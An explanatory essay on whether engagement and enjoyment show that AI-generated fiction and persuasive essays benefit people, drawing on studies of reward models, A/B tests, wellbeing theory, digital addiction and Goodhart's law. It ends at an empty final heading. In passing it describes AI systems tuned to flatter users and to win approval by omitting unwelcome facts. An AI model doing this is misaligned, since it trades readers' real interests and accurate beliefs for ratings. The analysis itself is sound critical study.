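# Engagement and enjoyment as evidence that AI-generated fiction and persuasive content benefit people

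## What do engagement, enjoyment and benefit mean?

Language models now write serial novels, play characters in interactive stories and argue for political positions. Developers often judge this material by how long users stay, whether they come back and whether they say they liked it. One argument for treating a popular system as beneficial is that people would not keep returning to something that did nothing for them. Whether that argument holds depends on what engagement, enjoyment and benefit are, and on how closely they are related.

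A reader might spend three hours every night on a serial novel written by a language model and give every chapter the top rating. The hours show that the reader keeps choosing the serial over whatever else is available at that time. The ratings show that the reader approved of each chapter when asked. The reader probably enjoys the serial. But neither record shows how the reader would otherwise have spent those evenings, perhaps sleeping more, reading a human-written novel or phoning a friend. Without some idea of that, nobody can tell whether the serial has made the reader's life better, worse or much the same.

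### Five things to keep apart

Researchers have measures for each of the things that the example treats as one. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for engagement at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with friends, mentors and fictional characters played by a model. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured enjoyment, wanting and wellbeing separately in the same people over a month.

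| Term | Meaning | Typical measurement | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | What users do with a system | Messages per session, time spent, share of users active on day 30 | Minutes to weeks |
| Satisfaction rating | A judgement the user gives of an output or conversation | A thumbs-up, one to four stars, a choice between two answers | Seconds |
| Enjoyment | How pleasant or likeable an experience is while it lasts | Ratings from 0 to 100 after each conversation | One session |
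| Wanting | The drive to seek or continue an experience, which can persist when enjoyment falls | Weekly rating of sadness that the conversations are over; intention to seek more | Weeks |
| Benefit | The difference content makes to how well a person's life goes, compared with what would have happened without it | Questionnaires on wellbeing, loneliness, depression and anxiety, plus a comparison group | Months or longer |

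The word "engaging" is confusing here because it can describe enjoyment rather than engagement. When Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate an AI from "boring" to "engaging", they were measuring enjoyment. Engagement is behaviour, such as how often someone opens a story, and a person can find a story very engaging but open it only once a month.

Ratings come from the few users who bother to give them. Chai's app asks for star ratings on only 5% of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, found that about one chatbot message in a thousand received a heart, and that people often left the heart as a friendly way of ending the conversation. A top rating for a chapter might likewise mean that the reader thought it was excellent, wanted to say thank you, or wanted more.

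All the quick measures are proxies, quantities measured in place of the one that matters. The people who use them often admit this. A later paper on chat AIs, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), defines engagement as average time per visiting user, after acknowledging that retention (the share of users who come back) may not match "the metrics that are of true interest". Han and colleagues say they do not try to optimise users' true satisfaction directly. Proxies are useful because they are fast. Irvine and colleagues could compare conversation lengths after twelve hours, whereas a day-30 retention figure takes thirty days and requires a group of users who stay on the same chatbot throughout. A change in how well someone's life is going may take even longer to appear, and an app's logs do not record it.

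### The inference and its premises

Written out, the reasoning from popularity to benefit has two premises:

1. People choose or enjoy X.
2. People choose or enjoy what is good for them.
3. So X is good for them.

OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and adds that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. This distinction is sensible for a tool, since someone who wants lab results explained would like to finish quickly. With fiction, three hours of reading may be what the reader wanted or may be a problem, and separating return visits from time spent does not help to tell which.

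Irvine and colleagues make a more modest assumption, that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. This links behaviour only to enjoyment. They take the purpose of a social chatbot to be entertainment, so they don't need premise 2. Anyone who cites their figures as evidence that the chatbot is good for people has to add that premise.

Premise 2 has some basis, because adults usually know their own tastes and circumstances better than an observer does, and a reader who gets nothing from a book tends to put it down. But it is not always true, since people smoke and stay up too late. At most it is usually true, so the argument depends on whether it holds for AI fiction or an AI's arguments. Three separate claims can lie behind the premise, and each needs its own evidence.

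Enjoyment may be part of benefit, though theories of wellbeing differ on how far this is true. If it is, three pleasant hours with a serial are good for the reader whatever follows, and no experiment is needed to show this. Harms such as lost sleep can still outweigh that good. And if the reader would have enjoyed the evening just as much with another book, the serial has added no benefit.

Or benefit may cause enjoyment. The reader might love the serial because it eases loneliness or helps with a difficult decision. In OpenAI's remark about return visits, usefulness is likewise the cause and returning is the effect. But enjoyment can have other causes. A chapter may also get high ratings because it flatters the reader's opinions, and a persuasive essay may please people because it is well written, even though its central claim is wrong.

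The weakest claim is that enjoyment predicts benefit, which requires only that people who enjoy something more tend to end up better off, for whatever reason. But a correlation found among human-written novels may not hold for the output of an AI system tuned to raise enjoyment scores, because the tuning can change how those scores relate to benefit.

### Liking and wanting

Premise 1 treats choosing and enjoying as interchangeable, but they can separate, and much of the evidence for this comes from research on drugs and food. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount how they came to doubt the prevailing 1980s view that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces the pleasure of rewards. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without relying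 on whether the animal seeks food. Berridge's group destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions of some rats. The animals never again ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when researchers infused a sweet solution into their mouths. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without any sign that they liked it better.

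From 1989 onward, Berridge and Robinson distinguished "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it. Wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones (Berridge and Robinson, 2016, *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction*). Their 1993 theory of addiction holds that repeated drug use makes the wanting system over-reactive in vulnerable people without changing liking. In one experiment, cocaine users chose between a button for saline and one for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more.

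Wanting can grow without liking falling. Robinson and Berridge say that readers have often misunderstood them on this point, and they accept some of the blame because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking as a declining line. They cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more while their liking for it stayed high and steady. So the reader in the example, who gives the serial top marks, could love it as much as ever and still read more of it than that love accounts for.

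Wanting in this sense also differs from what a person desires on reflection. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, marks the difference by putting quotation marks around 'wanting' when it means the urge that a cue can trigger. A reader who intends to sleep at eleven may still feel an urge to read the next chapter after that.

This theory does not imply that devoted readers are addicted. Robinson and Berridge developed it to explain drug addiction, and although they now extend it to some people with behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling, they stress that individuals vary widely. Even with heroin, only 25–40% of people who try it become addicted. Questionnaire answers are also a different kind of evidence from measurements of dopamine in rats. When Kirk and colleagues applied the distinction between wanting and liking to chatbots, they measured wanting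 by asking people whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over, and Berridge warns that people's reports of their own feelings can miss the underlying process. The theory does support a narrower point about fiction, which is that hours of use reflect wanting and liking together and don't show how much there is of each.

### How developers optimise what a model writes

The maker of an AI serial can adjust it to readers' reactions more directly than was possible with most earlier fiction. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and after that they use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in this stage the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and developers update the model to make high-scoring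 responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things.

For that last signal, developers need preference data, which record the outputs people approved of or chose. People can't rate every response a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments, and use its predictions as the score. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers now also use training data that models generate from written specifications, but human feedback remains central, and most preference datasets record what people preferred in the short term.

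Chai's early system used a simple method to make a chatbot more engaging. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, GPT-J 6B, on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. They then took preference data from users' behaviour. In the simplest scheme, a response counted as engaging if the user replied to it; in another, it counted as a failure if the user pressed the button for a new one. They trained a reward model to predict these labels. At each turn the chatbot drafted several responses, four in the first experiments, and the app displayed the one with the highest predicted score. This raised average conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%, without further training of the chatbot itself.

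Such figures come from A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its reward, at different weights, with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on Meta's users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with no weight on hearts, and the version with the heaviest weight received 28% more.

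Developers also use A/B tests to choose which model to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and that one candidate stood out in that month's tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Optimisation can therefore happen both when developers train a model and when they choose among finished ones. A fiction app whose model was never trained on readers' ratings would still be an optimised system if its owner kept whichever version people read for longest.

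### Randomised trials, comparators and effect sizes

An A/B test is an experiment, so Meta's shows that the change in training caused the extra hearts. To learn about benefit, researchers apply the same design to outcomes that matter more. Comparing heavy users with light ones is not enough to show cause. In a study of emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI found worse outcomes among people with extended daily use but cautioned against treating the correlation as causal. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or talking more may make people lonelier. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them reflects the treatment or luck. Trials report dropout because heavy or uneven dropout can make the groups differ for other reasons.

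The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a good example to follow. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship. About 91% of those who began the trial finished it, and dropout did not differ between the groups. On the 0–100 scale, people rated the warm versions 7.4 percentage points more engaging than the cold ones. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was about 5.4 to 9.5 points.

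A percentage-point change is the difference between two percentages, while a percentage change is relative to the starting value. Meta's 28% increase was from a very small base. If the comparison version received hearts on roughly the usual one message in a thousand, the winning version received about 13 per 10,000 messages instead of 10, a gain of about 0.03 percentage points.

Researchers often report effects on wellbeing in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Kirk and colleagues found a difference in emotional health of 0.00 standard deviations between warm and cold versions, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any effect in either direction is probably very small.

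That zero depends on the comparator, the alternative against which a trial measures its effect. The comparator here was a colder AI, so the result cannot show whether a month with either version was better than a month with neither. Kirk and colleagues did follow a second group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and the researchers treat that comparison as non-causal. A trial of the nightly serial would also have to choose a comparator. Assigning some readers to a human-written serial would test whether it matters that a model wrote the story. To test whether the serial benefits readers at all, the trial would need a group who spend their evenings as usual.

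## When is enjoyment itself a benefit?

A funny novel might leave a reader calmer or less lonely the next week. Calm and company matter largely because they feel better than the alternatives, so it would be odd to count them as benefits but not the evening the reader spent laughing. This is the best reason for treating enjoyment as a benefit, and it applies to a story by a language model as much as to one by a person.

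How strongly enjoyment supports the claim that people benefit depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call wellbeing. Most philosophical theories of wellbeing are versions of hedonism, desire-satisfaction theory or objective-list theory.

### What the theories imply about a pleasant story

Suppose someone spends an hour reading a comic story written by a model, enjoys it and forgets it by morning. The story has no other effect on anyone.

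In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, the philosopher Roger Crisp defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good for any being, and that only its pleasantness makes it good. On this view, a story benefits a reader exactly as much as the reader enjoys it. It doesn't matter who wrote the story, whether it is good literature, or whether the reader wrongly believed a person wrote it, as long as that mistake never causes displeasure.

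*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes desire-satisfaction theories as holding that "wellbeing is a matter of getting what you want". On these theories, a story is good for someone who wanted an easy hour and got one. Someone who wanted to read what another human being finds funny, and unknowingly read a model's work, did not get what they wanted, however much they laughed. A desire-satisfaction theory also needs an account of which desires count. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that genuine attractions contribute to wellbeing but mere dispositions to behave in some way do not. If Heathwood is right, satisfying an urge to open the next chapter may add nothing to a reader's wellbeing when the urge is of the kind that Berridge and Robinson found could grow without any increase in pleasure.

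Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. By this standard, the comic story benefits its reader only by giving pleasure. A duller story might benefit its reader more if it had lasting effects, such as the better understanding of other people that some psychologists claim for fiction. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, also lists perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in exercising human capacities excellently. An hour of light reading may add little to a good life on that view, even if it was delightful.

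So the disagreement is fairly small for harmless entertainment, but larger for persuasive content. Suppose a reader greatly enjoys an elegant AI-written essay that gives them a false belief about housing policy, and they never discover the error. For a hedonist, the reader is worse off only if the belief leads to something unpleasant. On a desire theory the reader has lost something anyway, because most people want their beliefs to be true. The same holds on any list of goods that includes knowledge. Enjoying an argument is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than enjoying a story, unless hedonism is correct.

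### The experience machine

For decades many philosophers believed that a thought experiment Robert Nozick published in 1974 had refuted hedonism. Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and inferred that something matters to them besides how their lives feel.

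The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation: reality matters to so many people because it really is valuable. People's answers do not prove this directly, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them, and there may be other explanations. Felipe De Brigard tested one in 2010 by telling students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. When reality meant life in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose it. The encyclopedia quotes this result as 13% choosing reality, without mentioning the prison. When reality meant life as a multimillionaire in Monaco, half still preferred to stay in the machine. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, whether it is real or simulated, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. *Reality Doesn't Matter*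 (De Brigard, 2025) makes the case again and adds risk aversion as a further explanation.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias from both sides of the thought experiment. When given Nozick's version, 66 of 79 students preferred reality. Weijers then described a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and whose best experiences had nearly all come from the machine. About 55% of respondents said the machine was best for Boris. Weijers did not consider this strong evidence for or against hedonism.

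Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris stood to gain so much pleasure from the machine that people might choose it for him even if they thought reality was worth something. So Rowland made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The encyclopedia objects that participants had no option to answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference. A harder problem is that Boris gave up no happiness by living in reality, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism had a reason to choose it for him just in case.

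Some of the resistance may come from people's ties to family and friends. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) presents a later survey in which 42% of 140 Americans said it would be best for them to accept a place in a machine. In a version where all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% of 101 respondents said so.

These experiments make hedonism more defensible than its critics assumed, though they don't establish it. The dispute matters less for judging fiction than it seems to, because both sides agree that pleasure is good for us and disagree about whether anything else is. The reader of an AI serial is also very different from someone in the tank, because the reader knows the story is made up and can close it and phone a friend. The comparison fits better when someone feels they have understood a political question but has been misled,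 since they have the experience of learning without having learned anything.

### Higher pleasures and adaptive preferences

Another worry is that even if pleasure is good, some pleasures are worth more than others. Jeremy Bentham held that push-pin, a children's game, was as valuable as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill thought instead that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and proposed asking people who know two pleasures well which they would choose. If nearly all of them would keep one even if it came with more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure.

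Mill's test relies on the judgment of people who know both AI serials and other fiction, so a million top ratings from people who read only AI serials would not show that the serials compare well. Mill's ranking would also make it risky to add up hours of enjoyment, since an hour with one book could be worth many hours with another.

Critics usually reply that Mill cannot rank pleasures by quality and remain a hedonist. If the higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, then the difference is one of quantity. If it is better for some other reason, such as its dignity or depth, then pleasantness is not the only thing that makes pleasure good, and Mill's view no longer fits Crisp's definition of hedonism. Mill's judges may also prefer what they have spent years learning to appreciate. An objective-list theorist can accept the first objection and add beauty or understanding to the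 list. But dismissing AI fiction as a low pleasure still requires evidence from readers who know the alternatives, not just a dislike of how it was made.

Desire theories have a different weakness because people can unconsciously trim their wants to fit what they can get. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called such wants adaptive preferences and illustrated them with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen worried that people in lasting poverty may come to want so little that they report being content. A lonely person might likewise stop hoping for company and say that a nightly story with a favourite AI character is all they want. If wellbeing is getting what you want, as desire theories claim, that person seems to be doing very well.

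Many desire theorists answer that only informed desires count, meaning those a person would have if they understood their options and had thought them over. The lonely reader might want friends again if making them looked possible. This answer protects the theory but weakens the inference from popularity, because usage logs reflect people's actual desires, which may not be informed. Others point out that adapting is often sensible. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that when disabled people say their lives go well, philosophers are too quick to conclude that they have merely adapted. The same caution applies to a housebound reader who loves AI stories. A critic who calls that preference adaptive in the bad sense would need to show that the reader would choose differently with better options, rather than rely on their own distaste for the stories.

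### Revealed preference and consumer surplus

When someone chooses one thing over another, economists infer that the person prefers it, and they usually assume that people are better off with what they prefer. This is called revealed preference. It has an advantage over ratings because every choice already involves a comparison with the alternatives. A reader who opens a serial at nine has passed up the novel on the shelf, a phone call and an early night. The observer doesn't need to know what the reader would have done instead, because the reader presumably knew.

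People who treat readers' choices as evidence of benefit usually also make a moral argument for respecting those choices. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that because adults know their own circumstances best, outsiders who interfere with purely personal choices are likely to interfere wrongly. A regulator trying to improve fiction could easily end up imposing their own taste on everyone. This argument supports letting readers decide for themselves, but it doesn't show that their choices benefit them, because people can have every right to choose their own books and still sometimes choose badly.

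Economists measure the benefit by consumer surplus, the gap between the most a person would pay for something and what they do pay. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) argues that changes in consumer surplus are in principle a better and more direct measure of changes in wellbeing than gross domestic product. For a free product, researchers can ask people how much they would have to be paid to give it up.

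Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this for AI tools. In March 2026 they asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the 1,908 usable answers to calculate the share of people who would keep their access at each price, then fitted a curve to those shares. The area under the curve up to $500 gave an average value of $124.50 a month per user. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gave a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the July 2026 figure at $183 billion. The number of users had grown since March, while the average value per user had fallen slightly.

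The valuations behind the total were very uneven. Half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11.40 or less, while 12% refused even $500. The offers were hypothetical, so nobody lost access or received any money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and say their estimate leaves out wider effects such as "digital addiction".

The figure is not much help with fiction. Some 84% of respondents used AI to look for information, and about half used it at work. Only 22% used it for "self-expression", a survey category that combined role play and games with chitchat and reflection. Those users were about four percentage points less likely to accept an offer than otherwise similar people, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This suggests they may value access more, but it can't be used to estimate the value of a story.

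### Choices people would undo

The best evidence against inferring benefit directly from people's choices comes from other economists. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. Some theorists explain the self-control problem with a two-system model of choice, but the researchers could measure it without settling on an explanation.

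In 2020 researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and used an app to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. That group used the six apps for 56 minutes a day less, a fall of 39%. Their use was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that, as habit formation would predict.

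A separate random draw gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits, which took effect the next day and which most of them could not immediately override. Although nobody paid them to use it, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This result complicates the argument against paternalism, because no outsider overrode their choices. The limits participants set one day conflicted with how much they chose to use the next, and we cannot tell from revealed preference which choice reflects what is good for them.

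Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of the time people spent on the apps, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits fade, and it comes from volunteers studied in the first year of the pandemic, so the 31% can't be applied to AI fiction. But a fiction app could easily use the same method by letting readers choose today how many chapters they can read tomorrow, and counting how many readers do so.

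The same experiment also gives some support to the other side. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later review, puts the cost of this overuse at about $20.3 billion a year for American social media users, compared with estimates of $50 billion to more than $300 billion in consumer surplus for each platform. People can use something more than they would like and still gain a lot from it. Paying people to cut back raised an overall measure of wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. The limits had an effect of 0.04, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

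Allcott and colleagues also suggest how to separate entertaining features from addictive ones. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would allow themselves more of the entertaining features and restrict the addictive ones. A cliffhanger could be either, depending on whether readers asked in the morning would choose to switch it off. Offering people money to give up AI entirely for a month cannot detect this difference, because someone who would like to read for one hour a night but reads for three may still want a large payment to go without.

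People can also be stuck with a product for reasons that have nothing to do with willpower. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, point out that the usual measure of surplus compares using an app with staying off it while others keep using it. If u(1, X) is the value of using a free app when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) is the value of staying off, this measure is u(1, X) − u(0, X). Whether people gain from the app's existence depends instead on how u(1, X) compares with u(0, 0), the value of a world where nobody uses it. If staying off makes a person feel left out, u(0, X) is negative, and the usual measure can be positive even for an app that makes its users worse off.

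The researchers tested this in 2023 with American college students. A student's answers could determine whether the researchers paid that student to deactivate an account for four weeks.

| What the student was valuing | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Needed $55 on average | Needed $47 |
| Quitting when other participating students had also received an offer to quit | Needed $39 | Needed $37 |
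| All participating students at their university quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Taken at face value, the TikTok averages imply that being off the app for four weeks while others used it was about $79 worse than having no TikTok on campus. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to stop. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that, when asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. Only 5% of respondents said the same of navigation apps, which hardly anyone uses out of fear of missing out.

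Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part, and people who love an app are probably less willing to risk losing it. The averages may therefore understate how much users value the apps. But even among those who declined the Instagram study, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, so many people use these apps and wish they didn't exist. The $124.50 valuation of AI tools is the same kind of measure as the valuation for quitting an app alone, which had the wrong sign as a measure of TikTok's benefit.

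A private story is much less likely to become a trap of this sort, because a reader who skips it misses no gossip. The risk would grow if a whole school discussed the same serial every morning. For a solitary reader with an endless supply of chapters, poor self-control is the more likely problem, but even then the reader may gain much more than they lose.

Enjoyment is itself a benefit according to hedonism, most objective-list theories and, when people want to be entertained, desire theories. Whether the content benefits someone overall also depends on the size and direction of its other effects. A comic story that someone reads on a train and then forgets has hardly any other effects, so whether they enjoyed it mostly determines whether it benefited them. Three hours of fiction every night for a year can change how much a person sleeps and whom they see, and those changes could outweigh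 the pleasure or add to it. The other effects of a persuasive essay can matter far more than ten pleasant minutes of reading, for example if it leads someone to change their vote or refuse medical treatment.

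## Why does optimising for engagement weaken its link to benefit?

Suppose that the stories readers rate most highly tend to benefit them most. If a developer has a model write a thousand stories and publishes the one with the highest rating, readers will still usually benefit much less than the rating suggests. Under some conditions, they would have been better off with a story picked at random.

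This weakening is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A small calculation shows how this can happen to ratings.

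### Choosing the best of a thousand stories

Suppose a story's rating is R = B + A, where B is how much the story benefits the reader and A is any other appeal that raises the rating, such as a flattering portrait of people like the reader. Across stories, B and A each follow a bell curve with a mean of zero, and B has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

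If appeal (A) varies as much as benefit (B) and is unrelated to it, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so the rating (R) has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The winning story's rating is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 above average. The share of this that is benefit equals the covariance of B and R, a measure of how far they move together, divided by the variance of R. Since A is unrelated to B, the covariance equals B's variance, and the share is 1/2. The winning story is therefore about 2.3 better for readers than an average one. Choosing by benefit directly would have found a story 3.24 better than average, so choosing by rating achieves about 70% of the possible gain. Chai's app selected much less strongly because it chose among only four drafts of each reply, and the best of four is only about one standard deviation above average.

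If appeal varies more, with a variance of 9, R has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, and the winner's rating is 10.2 above average. Benefit's share falls to 1/10, so readers gain only 1.0. The developer sees ratings improve more than twice as much as before, but readers gain less than half as much benefit. The appealing features do no harm here, but a story now wins mainly by having a lot of them, so the winner is only a little more beneficial than most.

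Finally, suppose that appeal tends to come at the expense of benefit. For example, an essay might please its readers by leaving out facts that count against them. Let the covariance of A and B be −1.5, a correlation of −0.5. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so R has a variance of 1 + 9 − 3 = 7, and the winner's rating is 8.6 above average. The covariance of B and R is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so benefit's share is −0.5/7, or about −0.07. The winner is therefore about 0.6 worse for readers than an average story.

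| Relation of appeal to benefit | Variance of A | Covariance of A and B | Correlation of R and B | Winner's rating | Winner's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, varies as much | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | +4.6 | +2.3 |
| Unrelated, varies more | 9 | 0 | 0.32 | +10.2 | +1.0 |
| Comes at benefit's expense | 9 | −1.5 | −0.19 | +8.6 | −0.6 |

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same share for selection above a very high threshold. If a is the variance of the goal (benefit), b the variance of the unwanted part (appeal) and c their covariance, the share is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). It is negative only when c is below −a. A covariance cannot be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so this is possible only if appeal varies more than benefit. If the conflict between them were milder, with a covariance of −0.5 instead of −1.5,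 the winning story would still be about 0.5 better than average.

When the winner is worse than average, as in the last row of the table, ratings were already negatively correlated with benefit across the whole thousand stories, and a developer who measured benefit in a reasonable sample could have noticed. If the correlation starts out positive and everything follows a bell curve, choosing from a fixed pool never makes the winner worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. Among the very highest-rated stories, ratings no longer help to tell better from worse, but average benefit keeps rising as the developer becomes pickier.

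The outlook is worse if extreme appeal is more common than a bell curve implies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when appeal has a sufficiently heavy tail, a higher rating goes with less benefit among the top-rated stories, even if appeal and benefit are unrelated in the whole pool. A story just above the threshold probably needed some benefit to get there, whereas one far above it almost certainly got there through extreme appeal. They roughly estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may be safe only for picking the top 49%. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and picking one story in a thousand is ten times as selective. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that researchers still need to find out how common such tails are in practice. Five-star ratings limit how far one story can stand out from the rest, but reading time has no such limit.

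Training on ratings can also change the pool of stories, so that ratings no longer correlate with benefit as they did among the old ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists this among four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and says that it often gives little or no warning. In another of the four, a feature accompanies quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Cliffhangers could work the same way in a serial, because skilled plotters use them and a model can easily add them to a dull plot.

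### When readers carry on without wanting to

Self-control problems like those Allcott and colleagues measured on social media also inflate the time people spend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host may think the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach.

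Their model describes a person going through a stream of items, which here can be the chapters of a serial. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts to the chapter just finished, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. The model uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that a chapter hooks the impulsive side, so that the reader starts the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
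- q is the probability, after each chapter, that the reflective side still wants more.
- v is the average value of a chapter to the reflective side while it remains interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the reader could do in the time a chapter takes.

As long as the reflective side is interested, the reader continues regardless of impulse. The reader is certain to read one chapter, then reads a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of chapters the reader wants is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each chapter is worth v and takes time worth W, so their expected total net value is (v − W)/(1 − q).

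Once the reflective side has had enough, the reader leaves at the first chapter that fails to hook them. They read one unwanted chapter with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds p/(1 − p) chapters on average. The reflective side gets nothing from these, and each still costs W. Adding the wanted and unwanted chapters together gives:

Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

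Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

If this utility is negative, the reflective side foresees it and the person never opens the app, so length and utility are both zero.

If v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the reader wants 10 chapters on average, which yield a utility of 10 × 0.5 = 5. With p = 0.5, the reader also reads an average of one unwanted chapter, which reduces utility by 1, so the session lasts 11 chapters and its utility is 4. If the developer makes chapters harder to put down and p rises to 0.8, the reader reads four unwanted chapters, so the session lasts 14 chapters and its utility falls to 1. The developer could also have reached 14 chapters by keeping the story interesting for longer. With p still at 0.5 and q at about 0.923, the reader wants 13 chapters and reads one more, for a utility of 6.5 − 1 = 5.5. Both changes produce the same average session length, but utility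 is more than five times as high when the story stays interesting for longer.

As p rises further, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, when they last 15 chapters and utility is zero. At p = 0.9, a session would last 19 chapters and leave the reader 4 worse off than staying away would, so a reader with foresight quits. The developer would see engagement climb steadily until devoted readers deleted the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility.

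### Why good intentions don't help
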